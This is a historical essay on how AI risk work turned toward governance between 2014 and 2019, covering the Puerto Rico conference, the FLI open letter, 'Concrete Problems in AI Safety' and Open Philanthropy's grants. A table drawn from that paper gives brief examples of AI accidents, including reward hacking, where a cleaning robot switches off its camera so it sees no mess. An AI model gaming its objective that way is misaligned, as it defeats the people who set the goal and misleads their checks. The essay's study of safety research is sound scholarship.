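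Tegmark's later recollections are more reliable about motives than about dates. 80,000 Hours' *Max Tegmark on how a ‘put-up-or-shut-up’ resolution led him to work* traces the conference to a resolution he made on 1 January 2015 to stop complaining about problems and try to fix them. But the guests arrived the next day, and Open Philanthropy had been waiting for the conference since 2014. He may well have made the resolution, but presumably at least a year earlier. His essay from the time, *Let's Get Prepared!* (Tegmark 2015), confirms the general aim. He writes that the most interesting question about AI is what we do about it, and the institute's answer was to bring in leading AI researchers, economists and legal scholars.

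### The open letter

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), which had helped to organise the conference, announced the letter on 11 January in *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015). More than 70 AI scientists and safety researchers had signed it by then, and more than 11,000 people eventually did.

The Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) is short and cheerful. The signatories observed that AI research was making steady progress and that AI might help eradicate disease and poverty. They recommended more research to make AI systems "robust and beneficial", so that they do what people want. They asked for research, not regulation, and did not mention superintelligence or extinction.

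Almost anyone could agree with this. The deep-learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun signed, as did Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Stephen Hawking. So did Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI and was a vocal critic of long-term worries. One early signatory wrote in *Artificial intelligence should benefit society, not create threats* (The Conversation) that researchers needed to work out, for example, how AI could make society more prosperous, even for people it put out of work. A signature was therefore poor evidence that someone feared a catastrophe. Narrower wording would have made each signature more meaningful but attracted far fewer of them.

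The letter could still make it less embarrassing to work on AI safety. A young researcher could now point to Hinton's name on it and assume that colleagues had seen it too. In this way it was a little like Yudkowsky's fire alarm, although it was not a warning that general AI was near. The organisers kept stressing agreement in public. In *Russell, Horvitz, and Tegmark on Science Friday*, Galef (2015) reported that all three guests on the radio programme had emphasised how much experts agreed. Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's head of research, said that accounts of his differences with Bill Gates over superintelligence were overblown.

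The signatories attached a longer list of topics, *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence*, which Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015) first drafted with help from many others. It gave law and policy serious attention, with questions about who is liable for a self-driving car's accidents, whether a ban on autonomous weapons could be enforced, and how to protect privacy. It cited a proposal by the legal scholar Ryan Calo for a Federal Robotics Commission. It also included the question of which AI policies were worth studying, and suggested judging them by criteria such as whether anyone could verify compliance.

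But they put all of this under short-term priorities. Their long-term priorities, for machines that might surpass people at most cognitive tasks, started with verification, meaning mathematical proof that a system has the properties its designers want. They discussed the difficulty of proving anything about a program that rewrites itself, which MIRI was already studying. A reader could easily conclude that lawyers should deal with cars and drones but that superintelligence was a problem for mathematicians.

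### "Concrete Problems in AI Safety"

The clearest case of deliberate framing was *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), published in June 2016. It set out five research problems about accidents, which it defined as unintended and harmful behaviour that results from poor design, and illustrated each with an imaginary office-cleaning robot. Its six authors worked at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, and two of them, Christiano and Steinhardt, had been in Puerto Rico.

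| Problem | What goes wrong | The cleaning robot |
|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | The goal leaves out things people care about | Knocks over a vase because that is the faster route |
| Reward hacking | The system meets the letter of its goal by cheating | Switches off its camera so that it sees no mess |
| Scalable oversight | People cannot check every action | Has to guess which objects it may throw away |
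| Safe exploration | The system does harm while it is learning | Tries a wet mop on an electrical socket |
| Distributional shift | The world differs from the training examples | Uses methods suited to an office on a factory floor |

The problems are concrete because a researcher can propose a solution, see how it fails and try again. To prevent side effects, for example, a designer might penalise the robot for every difference between the room now and the room at the start. But the robot would then also resist changes that people make. The designer could instead compare the room with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing. This is better, but "doing nothing" is hard to define, because a robot that suddenly stops while carrying a heavy box may cause an accident.

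In the introduction, Amodei and colleagues justified their framing by noting that public discussion had focused on extreme scenarios, such as superintelligent agents with badly specified goals. They argued that "one need not invoke these extreme scenarios" and that doing so could make the discussion speculative and imprecise. Olah (2016) announced the paper in similar terms on Google's research blog, in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*.

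A year later, Amodei was franker about the audience in Wiblin (2017), *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world*. He said that machine-learning researchers largely thought AI safety was about machines that malevolently attack their creators. Even those who knew better worried that talking about it would feed such fears. He thought this was silly, and wanted research that pointed toward general AI without constantly mentioning it. The "explicit strategy", he said, was to find problems with both a short-term and a long-term version. In one short-term example, a Google photo program labelled a Black person as a gorilla, partly because most of the people in its training pictures were white. The long-term version is a general AI that learns in a simulation and then breaks things in the real world.

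Amodei seems to have sincerely preferred the kind of research that his colleagues would respect, so it would be unfair to call this only public relations. He also told Wiblin that the older safety literature was too abstract and contained assumptions that nobody discussed, and that long chains of reasoning easily lose touch with reality without experiments. The framing also had a drawback, because some of those colleagues saw the results as ordinary machine learning with no obvious connection to general AI.

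*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* was well received by its intended readers. Amodei reported praise from journalists, AI researchers and people worried about long-term risk (Conn 2016, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety with Dario Amodei and Seth Baum*). Etzioni had said the paper came from "the right people asking the right questions", and several researchers had told Amodei they wanted to work on its topics. This audience was hard to win over. At that summer's White House symposia on AI, Ariel Conn had watched speaker after speaker insist on discussing only short-term issues, then raise control, transparency and bias when describing their own research. In 2021, Brian Christian, who had written a book on the subject, credited the paper with turning abstract worries into problems that were "shovel-ready for the ML community" (Wiblin and Harris 2021, *Brian Christian on the alignment problem*).

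The endorsements were not all independent. In a blog post also titled *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Karnofsky (2016) recommended the paper to anyone who wondered whether work on AI risk was tractable, and said it described the kind of research he would be most excited to fund. He disclosed that four of the paper's authors were friends and technical advisers of Open Philanthropy.

### Technical and policy audiences

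The paper expressed strong support for work on policy, then set the subject aside. MIRI also brought a technical agenda to Puerto Rico, and Muehlhauser had remarked in 2013 that technical work interested academics more than strategy work did. Seeking respect from machine-learning researchers favoured technical research.

Spending followed the same pattern. Farquhar estimates that technical research accounted for about 92% of the field's growth between 2014 and 2015, the period of *Superintelligence*, the Puerto Rico conference and the open letter. The new credibility was not the only reason for this growth, but if it had favoured governance from the start, strategy would probably have received a larger share.

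Fear of seeming hostile to AI probably also discouraged talk of regulation. Amodei told Wiblin that he was not trying to slow AI progress and might even speed it up slightly. The letter's signatories, too, were careful to put AI's benefits first. But none of them said they had wanted regulation and kept quiet about it. Many AI researchers may simply have opposed regulation, and in early 2015 it would have been hard to say what a law against catastrophic AI should forbid.

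Officials and policy scholars respect different things. A political scientist's career might benefit from a paper on arms races but would gain little from one on reward hacking. Dafoe presented AI risk as a problem of international politics, so political scientists could study it without becoming computer scientists. Government interest in 2016 gave such work an official audience. The letter may also have helped indirectly, because Musk and Hawking had both signed it and their fame could bring a concern raised at a research conference to a ministry's attention. Critics thought some early government reports relied too much on the two men. Most of this evidence is circumstantial, though, and much weaker than Karnofsky's testimony about his own reasons.

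MIRI's history fits poorly with the claim that credibility led people to governance. Its staff attended the Puerto Rico conference and signed the open letter, and Bostrom's book brought their arguments to a far larger audience. But they stuck to technical research, as did most of the machine-learning researchers who joined the field.

Endorsement therefore explains much of the field's growth after 2014, including Open Philanthropy's decision to enter it, but not why part of that growth went to governance. Until about 2016, the search for credibility probably held governance back relative to technical work. Later, it made AI risk a subject that a university could hire a political scientist to study, but it did not supply the reasons for studying the subject as politics, such as the danger of a race between states.

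## New philanthropic money

Another explanation of the turn toward governance is that donors paid for it. The open letter of January 2015 attracted money. Within days, Elon Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial, and Open Philanthropy later gave much more.

The strong form of this explanation is that funders wanted governance work, and their preferences created projects that would not otherwise have existed. The weak form is that researchers already wanted to do the work, and grants let them do more of it. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the grants, but knowing who had the idea first and whether the work had started before the money came helps distinguish the two.

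### Musk's gift to the Future of Life Institute

CSER (2015) reported that most of Musk's money would go to technical research and the rest to fields such as economics, law, ethics and policy. The institute announced the first awards in July 2015. It chose 37 teams from nearly 300 applicants and planned to give them about $7 million, some of it from Open Philanthropy, according to *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015).

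The main governance award was $1.5 million to Nick Bostrom for a strategic research centre, according to the Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched*. That was about 21% of the first round. Governance's full share was a little higher because a few other projects also dealt with policy, including one on keeping autonomous weapons under human control. But the institute held back another $4 million, and its second round, the *2018 International AI Safety Grants Competition*, concentrated on technical research. The centre received about 13% of all the money that Musk and Open Philanthropy put into the programme.

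The $1.5 million grant, shared by Oxford and Cambridge, was still large by the standards of governance work in 2015. If they spent it evenly over three years, it covered about a third of the whole field's spending on strategy in 2016, by Farquhar's estimate.

The ideas came before the money. Kumar wrote that Musk decided to fund the programme after seeing how widely AI researchers agreed with the open letter. *Request for proposals for Musk FLI AI research grants*, a post addressed to effective altruists, gives Bostrom's *Superintelligence* as part of his motive. Bostrom had therefore helped to persuade the donor who later funded his centre. According to the Oxford Martin School's *£1 million grant for research into long-term impacts of artificial intelligence* (2015), the money would make FHI the world's largest institute working on technical and policy responses to smarter-than-human AI.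 FHI was already ten years old, so the money expanded an existing organisation, as the weak form predicts.

There is some evidence for the strong form too. GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) reports that the institute had invited proposals for both research projects and new centres for policy and forecasting. So the institute had decided to pay for a policy centre before it chose Bostrom's proposal. CSER's *£1 million grant for research into long-term impacts of artificial intelligence* (2015) includes an abstract in which the applicants promised to study the strategic implications of powerful AI and the best policy responses to it. Bostrom's group would almost certainly have kept studying strategy without this invitation, but perhaps not in a joint centre with Cambridge.

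GiveWell reported that applicants asked for a total of nearly $100 million, about fourteen times what the institute awarded. This suggests that researchers had more ideas than money. But researchers can describe existing projects in words that suit a new donor, so the applications do not prove that this much interest in AI risk already existed. Open Philanthropy found the proposals strong overall, though it saw fewer very strong ones than the institute's early estimate had implied. It contributed $1,186,000 so that the institute would not have to reject good proposals. It thought some of the additional projects could probably have found money elsewhere, but it wanted the first programme of this kind to go well so that talented applicants would not be discouraged.

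### Karnofsky's case for the cause

In May 2016 Karnofsky explained why Open Philanthropy would make AI risk a major priority. He judged it by importance, neglectedness and tractability, the criteria he used for every cause.

The case for importance depended on the chance that transformative AI would arrive within 20 years. Karnofsky put this at at least 10% with moderate confidence, and at least 1% with high confidence. If preparation helps only in that 10% of cases, its expected value falls by a factor of ten, so the stakes have to be more than ten times higher to compensate. He thought they were, because misuse of AI or a severe accident could permanently damage the whole world. He chose 20 years because philanthropy often takes a very long time to produce results, so a donor who wants to build a research field has to start early.

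Karnofsky thought the risks were neglected because academic and commercial AI research gave people little incentive to study them. Musk, the only other large private donor he knew of, had turned his attention to OpenAI. Karnofsky also wanted more institutions with strong policy expertise. These institutions would consider how governments, companies and researchers should react in different scenarios, and work with AI researchers to identify signs that a scenario was becoming more likely. He suggested they might begin with nearer problems, such as the misuse of surveillance and drones.

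Tractability had long been his biggest reservation. He saw few "shovel-ready" grants, meaning ones that staff could investigate and recommend quickly, and he expected to spend more staff time than money in the first year. Open Philanthropy was already short of staff relative to its funds. It wanted policy institutions and had the money for them, but there were hardly any to fund. In the strong form of the explanation, a funder's preference creates the work, but Open Philanthropy's preference was public for some time before much work appeared.

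To test its plans, Open Philanthropy asked to speak with 35 AI researchers it did not know well, and made a particular effort to find sceptics. By the time Karnofsky wrote, it had held 25 conversations, about three quarters of them with tenure-track academics or senior researchers in companies. The staff met fewer strong sceptics than they had expected, and most of the researchers seemed generally supportive. This is fairly weak evidence of agreement, because a few prominent researchers who might have been highly sceptical declined to talk, most of the others had not spent much time on the subject, and anyone might be polite to a possible donor. Karnofsky became only slightly more confident, and still listed the danger of an "echo chamber" in which his closest advisers and other effective altruists reinforced his views.

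### Policy analysis from a funder who doubted regulation

Karnofsky was interested in policy institutions even though he thought that regulating AI in 2016 would probably be unhelpful or even harmful, because it could slow down systems that did a lot of good and posed few risks, or drive research underground or abroad. His fear that governments might act too soon differed from Yudkowsky's earlier doubt that political strategies would work in time.

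He also saw that his own grants could make this more likely. Someone paid to study the misuse of AI has an incentive to attract attention to it, and attention can lead to hasty laws. But he believed exaggerated press coverage had already made premature regulation a real danger, so staying out of policy would not prevent it. He was therefore willing to pay for credible, public analysis of whether and when governments should act, even if the analysts argued against regulation for the foreseeable future.

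Open Philanthropy had held much the same view the year before. In its 2015 overview of the cause, GiveWell guessed that careful attention to policy would make unwarranted regulation less likely and any eventual regulation more effective. It also expected technical research to reduce the pressure for laws, because governments might worry less if computer scientists were visibly taking the risks seriously.

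The overview also identified a gap in existing work. Amodei had suggested that one of the most serious and least studied risks was that advanced AI might destabilise relations between states, including nuclear deterrence, and MIRI and FHI had not made such dangers a major focus. So the funder was interested in international politics by August 2015, well before its first grants to political scientists and lawyers. This is some of the better evidence for the strong form, though Shulman and Armstrong had described much of the problem in 2011.

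Policy analysis also works as insurance, for the reason Dafoe later gave for training experts early. But this depends on choosing analysts who will tell a government to do nothing when that is the right advice. An institute that keeps concluding there is nothing to regulate may struggle to keep anyone interested.

### How Open Philanthropy divided its money

A year after Karnofsky's post, Open Philanthropy still did not know how to build a governance field. Daniel Dewey, who ran its AI programme and had earlier worked at FHI, said in a talk, *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* (2017), that he wanted people who understood geopolitics, machine learning and the history of technology policy, but that no academic discipline already contained such people. He described the work on strategy as "pretty scattered and experimental" and said it consisted of support for FHI, a few trial grants to academics,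 and many conversations with governments, companies and think tanks.

He was much clearer about technical research. Computer science departments already had people with the right skills, so Open Philanthropy could hold workshops, offer fellowships to doctoral students, and pay professors to take on students. He thought this was also among the best ways to prepare in case advanced AI arrived early, because the students only needed to redirect skills they already had.

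The grants followed the same pattern. These are Open Philanthropy's main awards for AI risk from August 2016 to the end of 2017, in millions of dollars.

| Date | Recipient | Amount | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2016 | MIRI | 0.5 | Technical |
| August 2016 | Center for Human-Compatible AI, Berkeley | 5.5 | Technical |
| March 2017 | OpenAI | 30.0 | Technical |
| March 2017 | FHI | 2.0 | Mixed |
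| May 2017 | UCLA School of Law | 1.5 | Governance |
| July 2017 | Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms | 2.4 | Technical |
| July 2017 | Yale University | 0.3 | Governance |
| October 2017 | MIRI | 3.75 | Technical |

Even if we count all the money for FHI as governance, governance received only about 8% of the total. The OpenAI grant distorts the comparison because it was so large and OpenAI also built AI systems. Without it, governance's share rises to about 24%, close to the share of the whole field's 2017 spending that Farquhar forecast for strategy. These shares are rough because the grants ran for different lengths of time. The one to Montreal, for instance, lasted four years, according to Open Philanthropy's *Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms — AI Safety Research* (2017). Still, the shares don't come close to showing a preference for governance. The new money does badly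 on the direction test until at least the end of 2017, because it expanded every kind of work, and technical research most of all.

New philanthropic money fits the timing better as an explanation of why the turn grew than of why it began. It probably did help the work grow in the case of Dafoe's largely unpaid team at Yale. Karnofsky had also announced more than a year before the Yale grant that he wanted to support such work, and some of the team may have started in the hope of a grant. If so, the funder's preferences would have mattered more than the dates suggest. But people who will work for months without a salary probably have other reasons for doing it.

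Two large gifts for work on the social side of AI came from outside the network. At the end of 2015 the Leverhulme Trust, a British charity that funds research in many subjects, gave £10 million for the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge. In January 2017 several donors, including the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman and the Knight Foundation, started the $27 million Ethics and Governance of AI Fund, mainly to support work at MIT and Harvard. Each gift was several times larger than the three grants to FHI, UCLA and Yale combined. The Cambridge centre included people from CSER who worried about catastrophe, but the fund focused mostly on the fairness and accountability of systems already in use. The recipients of the two gifts did important work on AI policy, but mostly on problems other than catastrophic risk. This suggests that money alone did not turn people toward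 governance, since these recipients would then have been at the centre of the change.

### The grants to MIRI

MIRI, like FHI, received money from Open Philanthropy, and it kept to technical research. The first grant to MIRI was $500,000 in August 2016. Good Ventures, the foundation that supplied the money, wrote in *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support* that Open Philanthropy had "strong reservations" about MIRI's research.

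Fourteen months later, Open Philanthropy awarded MIRI $3.75 million over three years. According to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)*, the main reason was a very positive review of MIRI's work on "logical induction", a method for assigning reasonable probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. The reviewer was an outstanding machine-learning researcher interested in safety, and Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone comparable who was so enthusiastic about the work. Open Philanthropy was still sceptical because of its other advisers' opinions, but it now thought the research had a real chance of being extremely valuable. It had also made more grants by then, so a large one to MIRI would look less like a special endorsement.

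With the grant, Open Philanthropy aimed to cover about half of MIRI's budget, which MIRI (2017) put at roughly $1.9 million for 2017 and expected to reach $2.8 million in 2018. MIRI planned to hire about ten more research staff over two years, mostly software engineers who could test its ideas in working programs. With ten times as much money, it said, it would first recruit faster and then, once that stopped helping, probably start separate initiatives to approach AI risk from other angles. So even a tenfold increase would have left its existing programmes technical.

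Open Philanthropy made a small grant, $100,000 over two years, through MIRI to AI Impacts, which studied strategic questions. The funder could therefore support strategy work without asking MIRI's mathematicians to change subject.

FHI, which had always studied strategy, used its grants partly for governance, while MIRI hired engineers. This contrast is evidence against the idea that new money naturally led organisations into governance. But Open Philanthropy gave MIRI general support and never made the grant conditional on policy work, so we don't know whether MIRI would have changed course to keep a donor. Having many donors gave MIRI some protection from such pressure, as 358 people contributed about $2.5 million to its 2017 fundraiser. An organisation with one donor might have found that pressure harder to resist.

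### The Center for Security and Emerging Technology

The best case for the strong form is the $55 million that Open Philanthropy gave Georgetown University in January 2019 to launch a think tank, but most of the turn had already happened by then. Adding this grant to those in the table raises governance's share from about 8% to 58%. Georgetown University's *Largest U.S. Center on Artificial Intelligence Policy Comes to Georgetown* describes the money as "creating" the largest American centre for AI and policy, and Open Philanthropy later wrote that its support had "incubated" the centre.

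The centre's director was Jason Matheny, who had run IARPA, the American intelligence community's research agency. Open Philanthropy explained why it funded the centre in *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*. It thought that if AI kept progressing quickly, people would demand government action more often, and the outcome might depend on details that were hard to foresee. It also thought that national-security officials cared too much about technological superiority. Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, had argued in his report *Technology Roulette* that superiority is different from security, because having the best weapons does nothing to prevent accidents or an unwanted chain of events like the one that started the First World War.

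Probably no one else would have paid for a new institute on this scale in 2019. Without Open Philanthropy's grant, Matheny could have stayed in government or joined an existing think tank, but he would probably not have had dozens of colleagues working on AI. Yet Open Philanthropy had wanted policy institutions since at least 2016. It made its largest governance grant only when it found a leader with the right experience, and it said it would have to reconsider its support if he left. Demand for advice on AI was also growing in Washington. Congress had created a National Security Commission on AI in 2018, and Matheny was a member. So the grant probably created an institution that would not otherwise have existed, but the institution also needed a suitable founder and officials who wanted advice.

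The Georgetown centre also drew on the field that earlier, smaller grants had supported. Helen Toner, its director of strategy, had worked at Open Philanthropy and then studied Chinese AI in Beijing as an affiliate of Dafoe's group at Oxford. Luke Muehlhauser, who investigated the grant for Open Philanthropy, had run MIRI until 2015. Few people had this kind of experience in 2015, and a $55 million grant could not have produced it immediately.

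### Donors' influence on the agenda

Some scholars think donors had a much greater effect on the field. In *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, Campos and Schiff trace how a small community of futurists and mathematicians became a well-funded movement with close ties to the AI industry. By their count, Open Philanthropy had given $330 million for work on AI risk by 2023, which allowed it to express its "strategic preferences and ideology" through many channels. Their chapter misdates some events, putting FHI's founding in 2003 and *Superintelligence* in 2013, so it is more useful for its argument than for its chronology.

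Campos and Schiff describe several dangers of relying on a few rich donors. Donors may fail, as the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried did in 2022. They may also have conflicts of interest, since funders who are friends with the leaders of AI companies may hesitate to support work that those companies would consider hostile. Campos and Schiff also think the movement treated AI risk too much as a technical problem, which left little for the general public to do. They place the main shift of attention to policy after the release of ChatGPT. This fits the pattern of the early grants and makes the turn of the mid-2010s look like the start of a much larger change.

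The community was small. When Open Philanthropy joined the 2015 grants programme, it disclosed that Nick Beckstead, who took part in the decision, had worked at FHI, and that MIRI's director shared a house with two Open Philanthropy analysts. FHI and MIRI had both applied for money. The disclosure let outsiders judge these ties but did not remove them, and a researcher who wanted a grant could easily have learned what the funder liked.

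Critics have disputed the $30 million grant to OpenAI more than any other. They argue that Open Philanthropy helped a laboratory grow and so sped up a dangerous technology. Campos and Schiff report a reply, citing Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune pays for most of Open Philanthropy's grants. The reply is that OpenAI would have raised the money from somebody else, or a little earlier, so the grant made hardly any difference to AI progress but may have given Open Philanthropy more say over safety. This is plausible for a company with rich backers. Political scientists at Yale had no such alternatives, so by the same reasoning, much smaller grants to them could have had a larger effect.

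There is little evidence that donors dictated the subject of governance research. Dewey said publicly in 2017 that he did not know how to build the field and asked his audience for ideas, and Open Philanthropy funded research at MIRI that it had doubts about. Donors may have had more influence over the kind of governance work people did. Karnofsky feared premature regulation and wanted independent analysis, and in 2019 Open Philanthropy recommended funding the Georgetown centre partly because it believed the centre shared its caution. A group that wanted to campaign for strict AI laws would have found it harder to persuade Open Philanthropy. It could still have campaigned with other money, but the largest governance grants in these years went to universities.

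## Organisers taking openings as they appeared

Open Philanthropy could not make its largest governance grant until a suitable person was available to run the new centre. According to the remaining explanation, the turn toward governance came mostly from chances like this. Field-building opportunism means expanding a field where people, posts and official interest happen to be available, rather than where earlier analysis suggested. The term doesn't imply a bad motive. An organiser who meets a gifted lawyer and finds her a job in AI policy is opportunistic in this sense, even if her work there does a lot of good.

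Several kinds of opening may have drawn organisers toward governance. Officials may have started asking for advice. Effective altruism may have had many able recruits with no background in machine learning, who could work on policy instead. Or some people may have wanted influence for its own sake. These explanations could all be true, but each would have left different evidence.

### Policy windows

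The political scientist John Kingdon gave the best-known account of openings in politics. He described three processes that run more or less separately: people come to see some conditions as problems, specialists work out proposals, and politics changes through elections, appointments and shifts in the public mood. The three sometimes meet for a short time, and a proposal can then get a serious hearing. Kingdon called this a policy window. Because windows close quickly, they mostly benefit people who already have a proposal and can attach it to whatever problem is in the news.

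Perry and Uuk (2019), in *AI Governance and the Policymaking Process*, applied this account to AI risk. They wrote that an issue becomes a policy problem when the public finds it intolerable, the government can do something about it, and people accept that it is the government's business. The framing of a problem also affects the response. A city may buy some special vans if it treats access for disabled passengers as a transport problem, but it may have to rebuild its buses and subways if it treats access as a civil rights problem.

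By these standards there was hardly a window for policy on catastrophic AI risk in 2016 or 2017. Governments were interested in AI, but mostly in its effects on jobs, growth and military strength, and the administration behind the White House reports left office in January 2017. Proposals were even scarcer. Carrick Flynn, who handled recruitment at FHI and managed its AI strategy programme, was well placed to know of any, but in *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy* (Flynn 2017) he could think of only three or four recommendations to governments that seemed sound despite the uncertainty. These were to fund safety research, commit to developing AI for the common good, avoid arms races and, more tentatively, set up joint research projects between governments in neutral countries. Brundage, who commented on a draft, had doubts about the joint projects because they might leak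 information and make the subject more political. He suggested that governments instead subsidise existing developers who agreed to inspections.

The openings that did exist were more modest, such as a university that would house a research group or a think tank that was hiring. Kingdon was writing about how governments choose what to act on, so applying his idea to jobs stretches it, but it is still useful for distinguishing an opening from a proposal that could make use of it. In 2017 an organisation could fill a new post in AI governance without a law to propose.

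### Demand from officials

The most direct evidence that people in Washington wanted advice is a reader's reply to Flynn's essay. Claiming an inside view, the reader wrote that think tanks were coming to see AI as important and that the Center for a New American Security had started an AI programme and was hiring. The reader also said that policymakers in Washington had paid little attention to AlphaGo but had definitely noticed Vladimir Putin's remarks earlier that month about AI's strategic importance. This is only one person's impression, but it was written in September 2017 rather than years later. If it is right, AlphaGo did less to interest American officials than the press coverage suggests.

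Demand of this kind came too late to start the turn. Putin spoke about three months after 80,000 Hours published Brundage's career guide, and by then Dafoe's team at Yale already had its grant. The White House workshops of 2016 were earlier, but officials who want advice on driverless cars don't need a superintelligence researcher. Another reader of Flynn's essay observed that people in politics were preparing for job losses from narrow AI, thought general AI was more than 20 years away, and had more immediate problems.

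Official demand explains the growth of AI policy in general better than it explains why people worried about catastrophe built their own field. If organisers had only followed that demand, they would have moved into near-term subjects, where most of the work already was. Brundage advised against making near-term policy work the main goal. He thought it was less likely to have a large effect because it had received more attention, and he recommended it mostly as a way to gain skills and credibility. The few places he listed for long-term research were working on questions that hardly any government had asked.

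A group that wanted to serve officials would presumably also have studied how officials make policy. When Perry and Uuk reviewed the literature on AI risk in 2019, they found plenty of work on what governments should do but very little on how a proposal becomes law or what happens to it afterwards. Their example was a proposal to build a limited AI that would monitor the world and stop anyone from creating superintelligence. Even if this were a good idea, a legislature might reject it or change it beyond recognition, and the agency in charge might gradually use the system for other purposes.

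Perry and Uuk also argued that the kind of policy affects the political conflict around it. A basic income, which might help if AI caused mass unemployment, would move large sums between classes and probably divide the whole country, whereas AI safety standards would mostly concern regulators, experts and businesses. They suggested that the order in which a movement pursues policies matters, and that it might start with ones that use little political capital, do little damage if they fail, or make later policies easier, such as creating an advisory body.

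They were proposing a new subfield, so they had reason to stress the gap. But one was an independent researcher and the other worked for a small effective altruist group in Estonia. If the main institutions had been set on exploiting political openings, it is odd that they left the subject to these two. Some opportunists act on instinct and never write down a theory, but the neglect still counts somewhat against the idea that governance work began as an attempt to use a policy window.

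### Recruits without machine-learning skills

By 2017 many effective altruists wanted to work on AI risk but could not do technical research. Flynn called the talent he had seen at FHI, across a huge range of subjects, astounding and humbling. His list of the expertise that AI strategy needed most included Mandarin and Chinese politics, international relations, diplomacy and defence, forecasting, economics and law, none of which required experience training neural networks.

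Brundage asked for only moderate knowledge of the technology. He suggested reading about three AI papers a week, with the aim of passing for an AI researcher in casual conversation at a conference. 80,000 Hours advised people with all kinds of degrees, so it was useful to have something to recommend to historians and lawyers who took AI risk seriously. This explanation passes the direction test, because a supply of people without technical skills favours governance over alignment research. It also fits the timing of the career guide fairly well.

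But the field could not employ them. Flynn wrote that a large majority of the people interested in AI strategy, including extremely talented ones, would find it hard to contribute directly in the near future. He thought the field mainly lacked people who could do what he called "disentanglement research", which means taking a question so vague that nobody knows which concepts or methods apply and turning it into questions that other researchers can answer.

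Flynn quoted an example from Ben Garfinkel, who asked in what plausible ways advanced AI might develop and how good policy would differ between them. A useful answer would help people identify the scenarios in which a policy helps and those in which it doesn't. Hanson and Yudkowsky had argued about such scenarios for years and still struggled to explain to each other exactly what they expected. Flynn considered Bostrom excellent at this sort of work, but thought the ability was rare and hard to predict from other talents. Flynn said he had tried it himself and failed.

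The field was also short of managers and teachers. FHI alone needed to fill four operations posts within a few months. In an appendix to Brundage's guide, 80,000 Hours asked Nick Beckstead of Open Philanthropy to name three people who could supervise a doctorate in AI policy. He replied that he didn't know many who were taking students, and that Dafoe was the best bet. One of Flynn's reviewers described a circular problem in which the field desperately needed new institutions, but nobody could know which ones to build until researchers had answered more of the basic questions.

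If organisers had invented governance work to give spare recruits something to do, they would probably have created jobs that an able graduate could fill. Flynn's essay would have been a poor way to attract those recruits. One reader complained that it had both made him aware of the problem and put him off helping with it. Brundage was particularly excited about people who moved from AI research into policy, because so few people in policy had a strong technical background. We would expect the opposite if policy were mainly a home for people who couldn't do the mathematics.

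The supply of recruits affected which careers organisers encouraged. Flynn told people the field could not yet use to go to graduate school, gain experience and find influential jobs, especially in the American federal government. If the field had had fewer spare people, it would have had less reason to send them there. So recruits probably made the turn toward governance larger and directed part of it toward government, but they don't explain why FHI or Open Philanthropy took up the subject.

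Some people also became involved by chance. Flynn had arrived at FHI about two years earlier on a three-week contract as a temporary office manager, after flying from the United States at four days' notice.

### Influence for its own sake

A critic could easily quote some of the career advice from 2017. Brundage wrote that careers in policy "require being opportunistic and making good use of connections." He told future officials to aim for the most influential and relevant position they could get, and to be ready to enter or leave government during big shifts in power. The field had so few people that someone might rise very quickly. Flynn thought an important government post was worth pursuing even if the chance of getting it was small. Neither could yet say which policies these people should promote once they had the power.

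This advice can still be sensible. Flynn expected that many capable people might have to act within a very narrow period. If it takes six years to reach an influential post and a policy window stays open for 18 months, anyone who starts when the window opens will arrive four and a half years after it closes. If Flynn was right about the window, people had to seek influence before they knew how they would use it. But the same reasoning would suit someone who simply liked being important, so we cannot infer the motive from the advice alone.

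Outside researchers have studied how the community gained its influence. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) examined four of its activities: online forums and career advising, forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. They argued that these activities reinforce one another and bind overlapping groups into a single community with shared values and ways of deciding what is true. Its members then take jobs in technology companies, universities and policy organisations, which keeps its ideas in public debate.

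In *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, an episode of the podcast Overthink, Ahmed described how the project began. In 2022 she and four colleagues at Princeton looked at who had received grants from Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund and at the job listings on 80,000 Hours, and she interviewed people in the field. Most of her interviewees were very earnest, and many seemed to want a community where they could discuss these ideas and be taken seriously. Not all of them considered themselves effective altruists. She pointed out that the community had created its own philanthropies, think tanks and polling organisations. In her view it was using such institutions as their designers had intended, not distorting them.

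The study is good evidence about how recruitment worked, but weaker evidence about why the turn happened. It began about five years after Brundage's guide and took one of the richest donors the field ever had as its starting point. A community already attracting hundreds of millions of dollars would look more powerful and better organised than the handful of people who worked on strategy in 2017. The interviews also don't refute the complaint that the community crowds out other views, because earnest people can still build a network with too much influence.

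Jacob Metcalf, who co-edited the journal issue that published the study, made that complaint more forcefully in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024). He said that non-profits connected with effective altruism and longtermism, the view that the distant future should weigh heavily in our decisions now, were spending $10 million a year on fellowships in Congress. He asked how many other views of AI had gone unheard as a result. He mentioned the sum in passing and gave no breakdown.

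According to Ahmed, her team's work partly inspired *Washington Post* reporting on student AI safety groups and on the fellowships and boot camps that lead from them to jobs at AI companies. All of this describes a much later and larger operation than the one that existed during the turn toward governance. It shows what the government careers that Flynn and Brundage recommended could grow into with enough money, but not that anyone in 2017 had this in mind.

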